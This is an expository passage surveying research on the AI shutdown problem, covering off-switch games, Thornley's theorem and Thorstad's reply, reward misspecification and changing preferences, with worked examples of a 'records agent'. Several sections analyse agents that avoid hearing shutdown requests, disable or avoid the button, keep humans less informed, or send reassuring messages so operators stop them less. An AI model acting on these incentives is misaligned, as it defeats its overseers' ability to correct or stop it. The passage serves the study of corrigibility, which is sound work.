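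Operators can make their requests more informative by showing how worried they are. Suppose the operator sends an urgent request in 60% of harmful cases and 0.5% of harmless ones, and an ordinary request in 30% and 4.5%. The totals are still 90% and 5%, but an urgent request now has a likelihood ratio of 120 and an ordinary one 6.7. If all requests looked the same, an agent that starts with a 1% estimate of harm would ignore them, but an urgent request raises its estimate to 55%, so it stops. However, ordinary requests become weaker evidence of harm. An agent that starts at 3% would have obeyed the old kind of request, but an ordinary one now raises its estimate only to 17%, so it carries on.

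### Preferring to stop once asked

An agent can prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses this point to answer a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. The agent compares what it would get if someone pressed the button with what it would get if no one did. Thornley assumes that it prefers a higher chance of the better prospect, and that it cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He also makes standard assumptions from decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. On these assumptions, an agent that would rather stay on always chooses the action that makes a press least likely, and an agent that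 would rather be off presses the button itself.

Thorstad compares this agent with his dog. When the dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers eating it to leaving it, but once he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to do so. Thornley's theorem covers only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step, in which a human may request shutdown and the agent updates its beliefs before deciding what to do about the button. Benavoli and colleagues build a similar step into their signalling game, where the human sends any shutdown instruction together with their preferences.

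In Thorstad's version, the request changes what the agent expects to happen if it continues. He argues that human interference is a credible signal that the result may be catastrophic, so many agents would want to be shut down. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, which holds even if the agent has no objection to tampering with its shutdown button. For example, the records agent that starts with a 10% estimate of harm values continuing at 6 before a request and −16.7 after it.

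The request also makes blocking the button disobedient, not just a way to stay on. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will object to disobeying, whatever the result. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that only what follows an action matters.

An agent that counts disobedience as a loss can stop even when the evidence alone is too weak to make it stop. An agent that starts with a 1% probability that its job is harmful still values continuing at 3.8 after a request. It will stop if it counts disobedience as a loss of more than 3.8, and a loss of more than 10 would stop it however sure it was that the job was harmless. In an assistance game, this loss can come from the human's utility function, because people often mind when a machine ignores them. The agent then has to estimate how much they mind.

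However, an agent that objects only to disobeying requests it has heard may try to avoid receiving any. At 1%, a job that nobody can interrupt is worth 9.6, and one in which the agent obeys every request is worth about 9.4, so the agent gains by preventing the operator from interrupting. Thorstad's statement of the shutdown problem requires that the agent not prevent requests, but in his model the human can make a request before the agent can act. He could reply that an agent that respects people's preferences wouldn't silence them either. That is plausible, but it requires a broader kind of respect than obedience.

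### How much the agent has to care

Thorstad's argument applies to agents that take people's warnings seriously and give some weight to what people want. He objects to using Thornley's theorem to argue that machines could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut them down. Anyone who argues this way, he says, has to assume that the agents will be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned about them, even when people state their preferences emphatically. He doesn't try to prove that future systems will avoid these faults. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of this without being dangerous, and gives his dog as an example.

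Even an agent that learned to care about people in training might not do so in an unfamiliar situation. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made a formal argument for this worry in 2023. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that lead to the best behaviour in training. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of those two outcomes produces one that favours staying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. The agent is equally likely to have learned either function. The more states there are that the agent can keep returning to, the more functions favour staying on.

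Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Trained systems learn general features of situations, so one that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino snake either, even if it had never encountered one. He expects systems to generalize in the same way when they receive a clear and urgent shutdown request in a new setting, and he finds little experimental evidence that language models resist requests whose reasons are clear.

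Thorstad is right that neither theorem is enough to predict catastrophe. But a designer needs to show that a system cares about people, not just that nobody has proved it indifferent to them. Thorstad also limits his argument to catastrophic cases, in which almost any concern for people would make an agent stop. A request to stop moving records is rarely a warning of anything so serious, so the agent has to weigh it against the value of finishing the job.

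### Agents that would rather not hear

The off-switch argument also assumes that the agent wants to learn what the human thinks. One of Neth's exceptions is an agent that follows risk-weighted expected utility, a theory defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In one version, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

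Suppose the records agent follows this rule and puts the probability of harm at 1%. Carrying on regardless is worth −30 + 0.99² × 40 ≈ 9.20. If the operator asks it to stop, the probability of harm rises to 15.4%, continuing is worth −30 + 0.846² × 40 ≈ −1.4, and the agent stops. But before the job starts, the plan of stopping on request and otherwise carrying on is worth

$$-30 + 0.999^2 \times 30 + 0.9405^2 \times 10 \approx 8.79$$

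This agent would obey a shutdown request if it heard one, but it does better by its own standard to make sure it never hears one. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with the same estimate would ignore the request, so it has no reason to avoid hearing it.

An agent that refuses to listen to the operator may shut itself down instead of staying on. If the risk-averse agent puts the probability of harm at 50%, it values waiting for the operator's decision at −0.67 and shutting itself down at 0, so it shuts down without waiting.

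An agent that isn't sure it will update correctly may also refuse to listen, as Neth notes. Suppose an expected utility maximiser starts with a 1% probability of harm and thinks there is a 20% chance that a request would make it overestimate the danger and stop. If it updates correctly, it will still carry on, so hearing the request gains it nothing. If it overreacts, it loses 3.8 points on average, so it does better not to hear the request. At a 10% probability of harm, listening is worth 2.25 points more than carrying on, and a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a request would only reduce that to 1.8. A modest risk of faulty updating therefore changes the agent's decision only when listening was worth little to begin with.

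### When the signal may be wrong

Neth's other objection, which applies even to an agent that always values learning, is that the human's answer may not reflect what the human wants. A poor connection can turn "yes" into "no". People also lie about their preferences, deceive themselves about them, or misstate them for strategic reasons. An agent designed never to consider these possibilities would do badly at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

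Neth returns to the hotel that Rob might book for Alice, with a value to her anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. Now suppose that each answer has a probability ε of being the opposite of what she wants. She would like the hotel with probability 90%, when it is worth 45 on average, and dislike it with probability 10%, when it is worth −5. Asking and abiding by the answer is therefore worth

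$$0.9(1-\varepsilon) \times 45 + 0.1\,\varepsilon \times (-5) = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

This is less than 40 once ε passes 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The limit is so low because a correct "no" prevents an average loss of 5, while a mistaken one gives up an average gain of 45, and Alice is nine times as likely to want the hotel as not. If Rob is more confident, with a range from −1 to 99, Rob should book without asking once the error rate passes about 0.01%.

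Neth assumes that errors are equally likely however much is at stake. That fits a bad phone line better than a person who hesitates mainly over close decisions. If Alice is instead noisily rational and the range is again −10 to 90, Rob does better to ask until β reaches about 6.7. At that point she answers wrongly about 8% of the time, but mostly about bookings that matter little to her. So 1.2% isn't a general limit on how unreliable people can be. Neth's conclusion that deference isn't guaranteed still holds, because any fixed chance of a garbled answer is too high if Rob is confident enough.

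In the same example, deferring to Alice is worth less to Rob than hearing her answer and then making its own choice. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.7 and booking outright is worth 40. If Rob hears a "no" but can still choose, there is a 15.5% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and booking is worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8. Rob would therefore book whatever she said, so listening first is worth exactly 40, the same as booking outright. Good's theorem still holds, and Rob loses by deferring only because it gives up the option of booking after a "no".

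This difference affects how an agent responds to different kinds of off switch. A switch that cuts the power enforces the human's decision, so an agent that doubts the decision has a reason to disable the switch beforehand. A spoken request leaves the decision with the agent, which can safely listen because it can ignore the request. Neth calls this kind of incentive to listen "cold comfort".

Rob can correct some errors by asking again. If a bad line garbles each answer independently 2% of the time, he can repeat the question after a "no" and cancel only if Alice says "no" again. Asking is then worth 40.46, so it is again better than booking outright. Asking again won't help if Alice is lying or deceiving herself, because she is likely to give the same answer twice.

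### Doubtful signals and bad priors

A referee suggested to Neth that perhaps Rob ought to overrule a doubtful signal, and Milli and colleagues argued similarly that robots shouldn't always obey people who make mistakes. Neth accepts that Rob is being rational in one sense, and that its reasoning looks acceptable from outside if its prior is reasonable, but he replies that the prior may not be reasonable.

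Suppose the hotel's value to Alice is actually equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, but Rob believes the range is −10 to 90. If Alice answers wrongly 2% of the time, Rob expects booking without asking to be worth 0.3 points more than asking. Under the true range, booking is worth 10 points on average and asking is worth 17.5, so Rob's decision leaves Alice 7.5 points worse off on average. If Alice's answers were always right, Rob would have asked despite its mistaken prior, because either range leaves some chance that she would dislike the hotel.

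This weakens the main attraction of the off-switch game, which was that designers wouldn't have to write down human preferences correctly because an uncertain machine would let people correct it. Neth says that choosing the right prior over preferences is presumably as hard as choosing the right reward function, and designers have to worry about that prior when signals are misleading. In a higher-stakes example he borrows from Stuart Russell, a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine confident in the plan and doubtful about people's answers might go ahead without asking.

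### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A rational human whose answers always reach the system can still make the wrong decision for lack of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows what the action is worth, so their robot never loses by deferring to a rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. The human and the system each observe part of the situation, and the system then acts, shuts itself down, or waits for the human to decide. Both are rational and receive the same payoff, and they follow the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

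In one example, a human wants to delete some files, and an AI system has code that might delete them. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
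| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always waits, a human with version 1.0 blocks the code because they expect it to be worth −1 on average, while a human with version 2.0 allows it because they expect +2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The system can raise this to 1.75 by running old code at once and waiting only when the code is new. The human makes the same decisions as before, but old code now also runs on version 1.0, where it is worth 3.

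The system avoids the human's veto here even though the human is rational and both want the same thing. On version 1.0, the human cannot distinguish old code that works from new code that would crash the computer, so they would block the old code too. Waiting also conveys information, because a human who knows the system's policy can infer that the code is new when the system asks first.

If one side's observations add nothing to what the other side already knows, the better-informed side can make all the decisions. A system can then always defer to a better-informed human and never needs to defer to a less-informed one. Garber and colleagues show that there is no steady progression between these extremes. In their next example, the computer can run any of three versions, and the code is one of two types:

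| Computer | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A human who sees only the first digit of the version number blocks all code on version 1 and allows it on version 2. The system does best by waiting for the human's decision every time, which gives an average payoff of 1. A human who sees the full number also allows code on version 1.1, where it is worth +0.5 on average. That is the right decision for type B code and the wrong one for type A. The system now runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. The extra information improves the human's decisions overall, but the human loses control over type A code because the decisions about it get worse.

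Giving the system less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an assistant can fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but may introduce new ones. When it can tell whether the code has few, some or many bugs, it waits for approval unless there are many. When it can't tell some from many, it waits only if there are few.

Garber and colleagues find the same effects when the human infers nothing from the system's decision to ask. Giving such a human more information can even lower the average payoff, in one case from 1/2 to 1/3. The system may then gain by keeping the human less informed.

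### Why a little communication can reduce deference

In the file example, the system could avoid the problem by telling the human whether its code is old or new. The human would then make the right decision every time, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the system can report everything it has observed, always deferring is one of the best policies. This may not hold if the system has too few messages available to report everything.

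They demonstrate this with a game in which the system observes one of three things and the human one of four. In one version, all twelve combinations are equally likely and have these payoffs:

| Human's observation | System sees X | System sees Y | System sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 | −30 | −3 |
| 2 | −30 | +15 | −3 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | +3 |
| 4 | +30 | +30 | +30 |

With no way to send messages, the system does best by always waiting. The human can't tell the columns apart and allows the action only in the last row, so the average payoff is 7.5. With two messages, the system can tell the human whether it has seen X or Y, and the human can then also allow the action where it gains 15. The system has no message left for Z, but its mistakes there lose only 3, so it acts without asking. The average rises to 9.75. With three messages, the system can report everything it sees and always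 wait, which raises the average to 10.25.

With these payoffs, the system could also earn 9.75 with two messages by always waiting and using the same message for Y and Z. The example therefore shows only that deferring less can tie for the best policy. Changing the two losses of 3 to losses of 2 breaks the tie. Acting alone on Z then earns 119 points in total over the twelve cases, compared with 118 for always waiting. Without messages, always waiting is still best. With two messages, the system uses them where a mistake would lose 30 points and decides the less important case itself.

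Garber and colleagues argue that these policies can be worrying even though they give the human the highest possible payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. A system that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff may therefore do something people would object to. Garber and colleagues also note that their game lasts one round and that asking the human carries no penalty, and they leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

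The game suggests that an operator who stops the records agent needlessly may lack information rather than have poor judgement. Suppose the nervous operator stops half of all harmless jobs because the progress display freezes while the agent checks files. At a 10% probability of harm, deferring is worth 4.2 and carrying on regardless is worth 6. If the agent explains the frozen display and needless stops fall to 5%, deferring is worth 8.25. Explaining is therefore better than overriding the operator, provided the explanation is true and doesn't persuade the operator to ignore real faults.

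### Who is asking

The games so far have one human, but an agent in a company usually answers to several people, its principals, who may want different things. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the operations team and −12 to the legal team. The agent should stop if it gives the teams equal weight, but carry on if it gives operations twice as much. The agent can learn what the legal team wants from its shutdown request, but not how much weight to give that team. Neither option is better for both teams, so Benavoli and colleagues' rule for a single undecided person doesn't settle the choice either, and someone with authority over both teams has to decide.

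Disagreement also gives people a reason to send the strategic signals that Neth describes. If urgent requests are more likely to stop the agent, the legal team may mark every request as urgent. The agent will then learn to treat the team's urgent requests as weak evidence of harm, even when they are sincere.

People who want the same thing can still disagree about whether the job is harmful. Suppose two operators watch the records agent independently, each with the usual error rates, and only one asks for shutdown. The request has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of harm, and the other operator's silence has a ratio of 9.5 against it, so the combined ratio is only 1.9 in favour of harm. An agent that started at 10% now puts the probability of harm at 17% and carries on. With one operator, the same request would have stopped it, so adding a second means that neither can stop the agent alone.

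The company could instead fix in advance whose request stops the job. The rule it chooses affects how willing the agent is to accept it:

| Who can stop the job | Harmful jobs stopped | Harmless jobs stopped | Agent gains by deferring if harm is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.75% | 3.2% |
| Two acting together | 81% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

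Letting either operator stop the job prevents almost all the harm, but it also causes more needless stops, which give a confident agent more reason to resist. Requiring both operators to agree gives the agent almost no reason to resist, but it misses nearly a fifth of the harmful jobs.

The agent may also doubt that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. Suppose an outsider sends a fake shutdown request during 10% of jobs, whether or not the job is harmful, and the agent can't tell it from a real one. Requests then arrive in 91% of harmful jobs and 14.5% of harmless ones, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 18 to 6.3. The agent obeys only if it put the probability of harm above 5% before the request.

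The agent's judgement of whether a request is fake also depends on its prior. An agent that starts with a 10% probability that its work is harmful infers a 39% chance that only the outsider has asked, while one that starts at 1% infers a 62% chance. The more certain the agent is that its work is harmless, the more readily it dismisses a real operator as an impostor, which is another form of Neth's worry about bad priors.

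A person's authority to stop the agent is separate from the evidence their request provides about harm. A cleaner who reports smoke in the server room has no authority over the agent, but the report is a very good reason to stop. An operator has that authority and may use it only because another job needs the server, which is no evidence that moving the records is harmful. The agent should stop in both cases, but if it treats the operator's request as a sign of harm, it will overestimate the risk of similar jobs in future.

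When the agent doubts who sent a request, it can pause and check. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the job is harmful, and a shutdown request that may be fake raises this to 6%. Carrying on then has an expected value of 7.6 points. If pausing to call the operator loses one point and the call reveals whether the job is harmful, pausing has an expected value of 8.4 points. The advantage disappears if the pause does damage, for example by leaving the company without access to half of its records.

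## Where the inference goes wrong

If the records agent's operator has never pressed the off switch, she may be content with the agent's work, she may not know that the switch exists, or she may lack the authority to use it. Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, but only the first implies that she approves of the jobs she let run. To learn preferences from behaviour, an agent has to assume something about how people's choices depend on what they want. Some wrong assumptions persist however much data the agent gets, and such errors are usually called misspecification.

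### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given some planner, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

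At least three pairs fit an operator who never presses the switch:

1. She wants every job to continue, and she acts on what she wants.
2. She wants every job to stop, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.
3. She has no preferences and leaves the switch alone out of habit.

Watching the operator for longer does not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it remains even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her does not remove it either, because her answer is more behaviour, which fits both a sincere operator and one who always says the reverse of what she means.

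Without further assumptions, an agent cannot protect itself well against choosing the wrong pair. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the human's behaviour would give it at least half the largest possible loss. For example, if continuing and stopping can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible loss is 2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them loses at most 1 on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss.

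Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that this rule favours the wrong pairs. A few extra lines can turn a program for the person's behaviour into an absurd explanation, such as that the person has no preferences, or that they value doing exactly what they do. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour, because a short program can work out the behaviour from the pair, so the absurd explanations are among the simplest.

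Reversing both halves of a pair also takes only a few extra lines. The explanation that the operator wants harmful jobs to finish and is fairly bad at choosing is about as simple as the explanation that she wants harmless jobs to finish and is fairly good at choosing. Both fit an operator who asks for shutdown in 90% of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. An agent that adopted the reversed explanation would still conclude from a request that the job is probably harmful, but it would take this as a reason to continue.

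These results hold only for programming languages that can express operations such as sign reversal with little code, because the length of a program depends on its language. The further claim that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to the complexity of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a person has to include many such details. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which cultures disagree about and individuals change their minds about. But the reversal result does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an agent cannot use simplicity alone to decide whether to obey.

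People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The noisily rational model is an assumption of this kind. It rules out the reversed operator from the start, because in this model people choose better options more often than worse ones. An agent can therefore learn preferences if its designers supply such a model and the model is roughly right about the person.

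### What an unused switch shows

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) follows Jeon and colleagues in treating an operator who leaves the switch unused as having chosen the robot's planned route. This is reasonable if she knows about the switch and is content. If she doesn't know about it or can't use it, the model includes an option she never had. Freedman and colleagues studied errors about which options people have. Skalse and Abate report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that such errors can be catastrophic in some cases.

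Suppose the records agent starts on a new kind of job, which is either always harmful or always harmless, and puts the probability of harm at 10%. The first job finishes without a shutdown request. If the operator was watching and could have stopped it, the probability of harm falls to 1.2%, and the agent would override a shutdown request on the second job. If she wasn't watching or couldn't have stopped it, the probability stays at 10%, and once she learns to use the switch, deferring on the second job is worth 2.25 points more than carrying on. The agent should keep deferring unless it is at least 93% sure that she was watching the first job and could have pressed the switch.

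A long silence can be evidence that the operator is unaware or unable to press the switch, rather than content. The usual operator stops 5% of harmless jobs, so the chance that she lets 100 of them run without a shutdown request is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An operator who cannot press the switch lets all 100 run. If the agent starts with a 1% chance that the operator is unaware or unable, 100 jobs without a request raise that chance to 63%. An agent whose model contains only attentive operators cannot draw this conclusion and counts the silence as 100 approvals.

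### How much error a model can tolerate

Any model of human choice will be imperfect, so it matters how quickly errors in the model lead to errors in the inferred preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors each of the standard models tolerates if the data are unlimited. A model that assumes people always choose the best option tolerates none. The noisily rational model correctly identifies the best behaviour for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and takes every other action at least occasionally, even if their mistakes follow a different pattern from the one it assumes.

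However, a system may need to know how people rank all the possible behaviours, not just which one is best. The noisily rational model can be used to infer this ranking if its noise level is wrong, but not if it is wrong in other ways. Deciding whether to accept shutdown requires some of this extra information. If a harmful job lost the company 10 points instead of 30, the records agent should continue until the probability of harm reached 50% instead of 25%.

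A wrong noise level is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards when data is unlimited, as it does for Milli and colleagues' maximum likelihood robot. Ghosal and colleagues' robot had limited data, so the same error could make it learn much worse.

Other errors do not become harmless with more data. In 2024, Skalse and Abate showed that a model with a slightly wrong discount factor can infer preferences that are far from correct, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviours in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and they describe reward functions that far apart as nearly unrelated.

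This happens because rewards at different times can cancel out. A person with a discount factor of 0.90 values points at the next step at 90% of what they would be worth now. That person is indifferent to gaining 900 points now and losing 1,000 at the next step, because 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0. An agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 values the same trade at −10. When it sees that the person doesn't mind the trade, it infers that the trade must have some other benefit worth 10 points, as much as finishing a harmless records job. The error grows with the size of the rewards that cancel.

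Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a model that is slightly wrong about the effects of each action. For example, an operator may leave the switch alone because she wrongly believes that shutting the agent down would erase the half-moved files. If the agent assumes she knows the files are safe, it will infer that she wants the job to continue.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also lead to large errors about preferences. With β = 10, a noisily rational operator presses the switch 49.75% of the time if continuing is worth +0.1 and 50.25% if it is worth −0.1, so a measurement error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The reversal hardly matters while the stakes are 0.1, but it could matter a great deal if the agent applied the same preference to a job with higher stakes.

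All these results concern the worst case. They show that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not how often people have such preferences. Designers can rule out some of these reward functions in advance, but they must be sure they have not ruled out the true one.

### When better models do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found more reason for optimism, although they too begin with a bad case. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and the inferred preferences can still be badly wrong. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the actions in the recorded data. In their example, the data contain one action, and the person is far more likely than the model predicts to choose actions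 in a tiny range around it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice.

They then assume a condition called strong log-concavity, which rules this person out. Roughly, it means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further will not make the action attractive again. For instance, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will not make them prefer vanilla. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person, so a better model tightens that limit. Hong and colleagues show with a counterexample that the condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks.

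Hong and colleagues ran experiments in grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In the grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too much about immediate rewards. In Lunar Lander, some simulated players misjudged how the craft would move, and others were still learning to land it. They also had ten real people play and trained a policy to imitate them. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as Hong and colleagues made the assumed model more like the imitated players.

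This is encouraging, but the learner already knew nearly everything about the task. In the grid worlds, it had to infer only one number, the value of reaching the goal, and in Lunar Lander, it had to infer only the position of the landing pad. Because there was only one thing to learn, it could not overlook a consideration the way the records agent might overlook a court order.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank behaviours in opposite orders. They add that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Even where it holds, the guarantee may be weak for people who plan far ahead. When the discount factor is wrong, the bound is multiplied by roughly 100 if the true and assumed values are near 0.9, and by roughly 10,000 if they are near 0.99. So improving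 a model of human choice is likely to help with familiar biases in simple tasks, but nobody has shown that it makes an agent's confidence safe to act on in general.

### Operators who are still learning

Most models also assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but a new operator may need several jobs to learn which faults deserve a shutdown. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer watching such a learner. The paper first assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss compared with making the best choice throughout shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn the best action simply by predicting that the learner's latest action is the best, but it cannot reliably learn how much better the best action is than the others.

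An agent watching such an operator could therefore learn that she stops jobs with damaged files, but not whether a damaged file is worth −3 or −30. The second kind of learner is noisily rational, and its estimate of the rewards converges on the truth. For this learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues can guarantee that rewards inferred from the frequency of each action also become accurate. The learner's mistakes are informative because it makes those that lose more reward less often. The agent still has to know that the operator learns this way.

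Some of a person's judgements are also less reliable than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings, normally assumes the same noise level for every rating. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the noise level so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. This would help with biases that designers can recognise in advance.

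The operator may also be learning from the agent. If she sees it continue confidently, she may assume that it has checked the files, and if she leaves the switch alone, the agent may take that as approval. Each then becomes more confident because of the other, although neither has checked anything. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) recounts a similar problem in economics, where Frick, Iijima and Ishii showed in 2020 that people who learn from each other's actions can all become certain of something false, even if their misperceptions of one another are arbitrarily small.

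### Preferences that change

In the assistance game, the human has one utility function that never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant that believes her preferences are fixed has to treat one of the two requests as a mistake. If it has many records of her wanting to eat healthily and only one of her wanting fast food, it will probably overrule the request for fast food.

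The inference is even harder if the system can change what people want. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three, so its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him.

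Carroll and colleagues count beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since all of these affect how a person judges an outcome. The records agent could change its operator in the same way. Suppose it puts the probability of harm at 10% and can send reassuring messages during a job. After reading them, the operator stops no harmless jobs and only 45% of harmful ones, and she rates every finished job at +10. If the agent maximises her ratings, the messages raise its score from 8.25 to 9.55. But the average real value to the company falls from 8.25 to 7.35, because more harmful jobs finish. The switch still works and the agent obeys every request to stop, but its messages lead the operator to make fewer requests.

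Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement the system should maximise, and find a problem with each:

| What the system maximises | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Their judgement at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| Their judgement at the start | Can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
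| The judgement they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve their views, and can still reward influence |
| Their judgement at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Their judgement of the next step only | Can favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One judgement that the designers select | Requires the designers to know which is right |
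| Only results that every possible judgement prefers to inaction | Again, often permits only inaction |

The third row can even work against the judgement it is supposed to protect. Carroll and colleagues imagine Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

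Planning over a shorter period helps in Bob's case, because the system has less time to benefit from changing him, but it hurts in the clickbait case, because a system that looks only one step ahead never accounts for people's later disappointment. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without such an answer. For shutdown, this means obedience alone is a poor test of an agent that can also influence when people use the switch.

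### A sign error in one system in ten

The errors so far have come from the difficulty of understanding people, but Carey shows that an ordinary programming mistake can have the same effect. In his games, a preference parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The system can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an action, and the system uses the recommendation to update its beliefs about θ.

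In 90% of systems, the formula is correct. In the other 10%, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In the 5% of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the average result is negative whatever the human does. With the best possible recommendations, it is −1.05.

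Adding an off switch changes nothing if the system decides whether to obey it. Suppose the human can ask for shutdown, worth 0, after the system has started the risky action. The faulty system is uncertain about θ and correctly updates on the request by Bayes' rule, but its uncertainty does not cover the mistake in its formula. Under that formula, shutdown is worse than continuing for both values of θ, so no belief about θ would make it stop. It can explain the request only as one of the random errors it expects people to make occasionally.

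Carey then considers a system whose programmers have hard-coded it to always shut down on request. The human recommends the safe action and asks any system that starts on the risky one to shut down. Correct systems take the safe action and earn 1, while faulty systems start on the risky one, receive the request and earn 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Allowing the risky action whenever θ was 0 would raise the average to 1.45, but Carey needs only one policy with a positive result.

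Hard-coding works only if the system reaches the state in which the human can use the button. If another route leads to the risky outcome, the faulty system takes it, because its model predicts that people will occasionally press the button by mistake and assigns no benefit to giving them the chance. Carey first tries giving the system a large reward for shutting down. He then tries a simple version of utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the system would expect from continuing from the same state.

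| System | What the faulty system does when θ is 1 | Average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for itself whether to obey | Ignores the request | Negative |
| Hard-coded to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but can avoid the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| Also receives a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, but so do correct systems | 0 |
| Indifferent, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | 0.9 |
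| Indifferent, and avoiding the button has a small benefit | Avoids the button | Negative |

The last row is realistic enough, because a system might find another use for the parts or computing power that the button requires. Giving the system just enough reward to make it exactly indifferent between the two routes leaves its choice undefined. If it breaks ties by doing what the human says, it defers in every state with a button, and the designers lose the benefit of giving it autonomy.

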